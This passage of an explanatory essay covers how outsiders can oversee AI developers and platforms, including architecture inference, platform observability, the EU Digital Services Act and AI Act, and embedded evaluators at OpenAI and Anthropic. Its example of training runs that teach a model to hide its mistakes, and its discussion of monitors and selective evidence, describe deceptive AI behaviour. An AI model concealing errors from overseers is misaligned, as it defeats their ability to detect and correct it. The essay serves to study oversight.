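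*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) addresses the problem for an outsider who gets less information than either 2024 paper assumed. It aims to infer a model's hidden dimension, number of layers and total number of weights.

Outsiders can therefore learn more about a secret model design than one might expect. But they learn mostly the model's size and its last layer, which matter more to a competitor than to an overseer. Knowing that h has 4,096 numbers, for example, does not help anyone find out whether one of them represents an intention to mislead.

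### Observability instead of transparency

Researchers who study social media and online marketplaces give "observability" their own meaning. In *Towards platform observability*, Rieder and Hofmann (2020) criticise the popular demand that platforms "open the black box". They define transparency as a state that either exists or doesn't, while observability concerns the conditions under which people can observe something, including who observes and with what tools.

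Rieder and Hofmann doubt that there is a single black box to open. An online advertisement may reach a user through a series of automatic auctions, each with its own algorithm and data. YouTube used one network to pick hundreds of candidate videos and another to rank them. Users' behaviour also feeds back into these systems, so the results change even when the company changes nothing. An audit that captures one moment follows what Rieder and Hofmann call a "snapshot logic", and its findings may soon be out of date.

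One proposal for overseeing platforms is to give outsiders continuing access to data on what the platforms do. A model for this is a German rule that makes petrol stations report every price in real time to a public body, which passes the data on to apps. Anyone can use the running record of prices to check whether a station raises them before a holiday. If the station had only published its pricing formula once, drivers would still not know what it actually charged.

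Rieder and Hofmann describe four ways for outsiders to get data about a platform. A platform can sign an agreement with chosen researchers, or build a public interface for accountability, such as Facebook's library of advertisements. Researchers can also reuse an API meant for software developers, or collect what appears on users' screens, which is called *scraping*. Before Germany's 2017 election, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates. Scraping works without the platform's help, but platforms can obstruct it. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying its advertisements this way.

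Both this idea and Kalman's rely on the fact that a record over time can reveal what a single reading cannot. But this one has no equivalent of the rank test, so nobody can prove in advance that a given stream of data will answer a question. Suppose a politician's posts reached half as many people in May as in April. The platform may have demoted them, or readers may have lost interest. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs an experiment or the kind of inside information that transparency advocates want disclosed.

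### Data access under the Digital Services Act

*Outside the Black Box* (Leerssen, 2024) contrasts rules that make platforms explain why their systems act as they do with rules that let outsiders see what the systems do. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, contains both. A platform must give a conventional explanation by stating the main parameters of its recommendation system in its terms and conditions. Very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users a month in the EU, must also keep a searchable public archive of every advertisement, with its sponsor, targeting criteria and audience statistics.

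Article 40 of the Act gives different people different access to very large platforms:

| Who | What they may see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Data needed to check compliance with the Act | Only for that purpose |
| Vetted researchers | In principle, any data the platform holds | A national regulator must approve them, and the research must concern "systemic risks" |
| Other qualifying researchers, including some journalists and campaign groups | Data that is already public | They can apply directly to the platform |

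A vetted researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and protect personal data and trade secrets. Leerssen points out that limiting research to systemic risks departs from normal academic freedom, in which researchers choose their own questions. The detailed procedure for vetted researchers' requests took effect only in October 2025.

Leerssen also found it unclear whether the right to public data obliges platforms to build an interface or merely to tolerate scraping. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

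Another part of the Act requires platforms to send the Commission their reasons for each decision to remove or restrict a post, and the Commission publishes these in a database. The entries leave out the post's web address to protect personal data. A researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech in March, but she can't read them to judge whether the removals were right.

### Evaluators inside the companies

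Until recently, outside evaluators of AI models mostly tested the final version shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Testing a model alone also cannot reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

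In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

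OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length, and the assessors published some of their own:

| Assessor | What it may see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and saved copies from training, training data, monitoring records | Six people for four months; only employees whom OpenAI has approved |
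| METR | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks; no publication of results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

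This is much more than the public or most earlier evaluators could see, but it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

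What an assessor can learn also depends on who chooses the evidence. Suppose five of a company's 100 training runs taught a model to hide its mistakes. An assessor who picks 20 runs at random has about a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all five, and her report will miss the problem even if it is accurate about the runs she saw.

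Some of the terms reduce this danger. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know what is missing and not mistake the gap for good news. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently.

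### What governments can demand

The companies can change or end these arrangements, because no law requires them. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined earlier that month to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

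Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission stronger powers over *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can fine a developer that refuses. Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, so how much the Commission can see may depend on how it and the courts interpret "appropriate".

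The Decoder lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since written that transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government agency to have the power to block dangerous models.

### The case for secrecy

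Developers have good reasons to restrict access. A thief with a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and fine-tune away its safeguards. A competitor who learns how a developer trained its model can save years of work. People can also exploit published rules. For example, a spammer who knows how a filter weighs each word can rewrite a message until it passes.

These are mainly reasons not to publish, and they are weaker reasons to refuse an examiner who has to keep what she sees confidential. Casper and colleagues describe ways she could study the model without taking a copy. She can use an API that runs her analyses on the company's computers, or develop a test on a mock model and have the company run it on the real one. If she trained a probe this way, she might receive only its error rate, not the activations. But she would have to trust that the company ran her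 program on the right model. She could avoid this by working in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.

Casper and colleagues warn that even an outsider with limited access may be able to reconstruct a model's weights from some combinations of weights and activations, so somebody has to settle disputes about what an auditor may access. They also point out that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

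Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry information to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two companies at once. In early October 2026, both companies were also seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

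A ban on working at two companies protects trade secrets without hiding evidence about a model. Letting a company control publication is harder to justify, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a company's training method rewards a model for hiding errors, a rival could learn from the details, but the public has an interest in the result. The company could let the assessor publish the finding and give the details only to a regulator. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is similar, except that the complete report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board instead of a regulator.

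Examiners also need to keep parts of their tests secret, because a developer can prepare for a test it knows in advance, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. An auditor can publish her methods and results but withhold the exact questions until she has finished testing.
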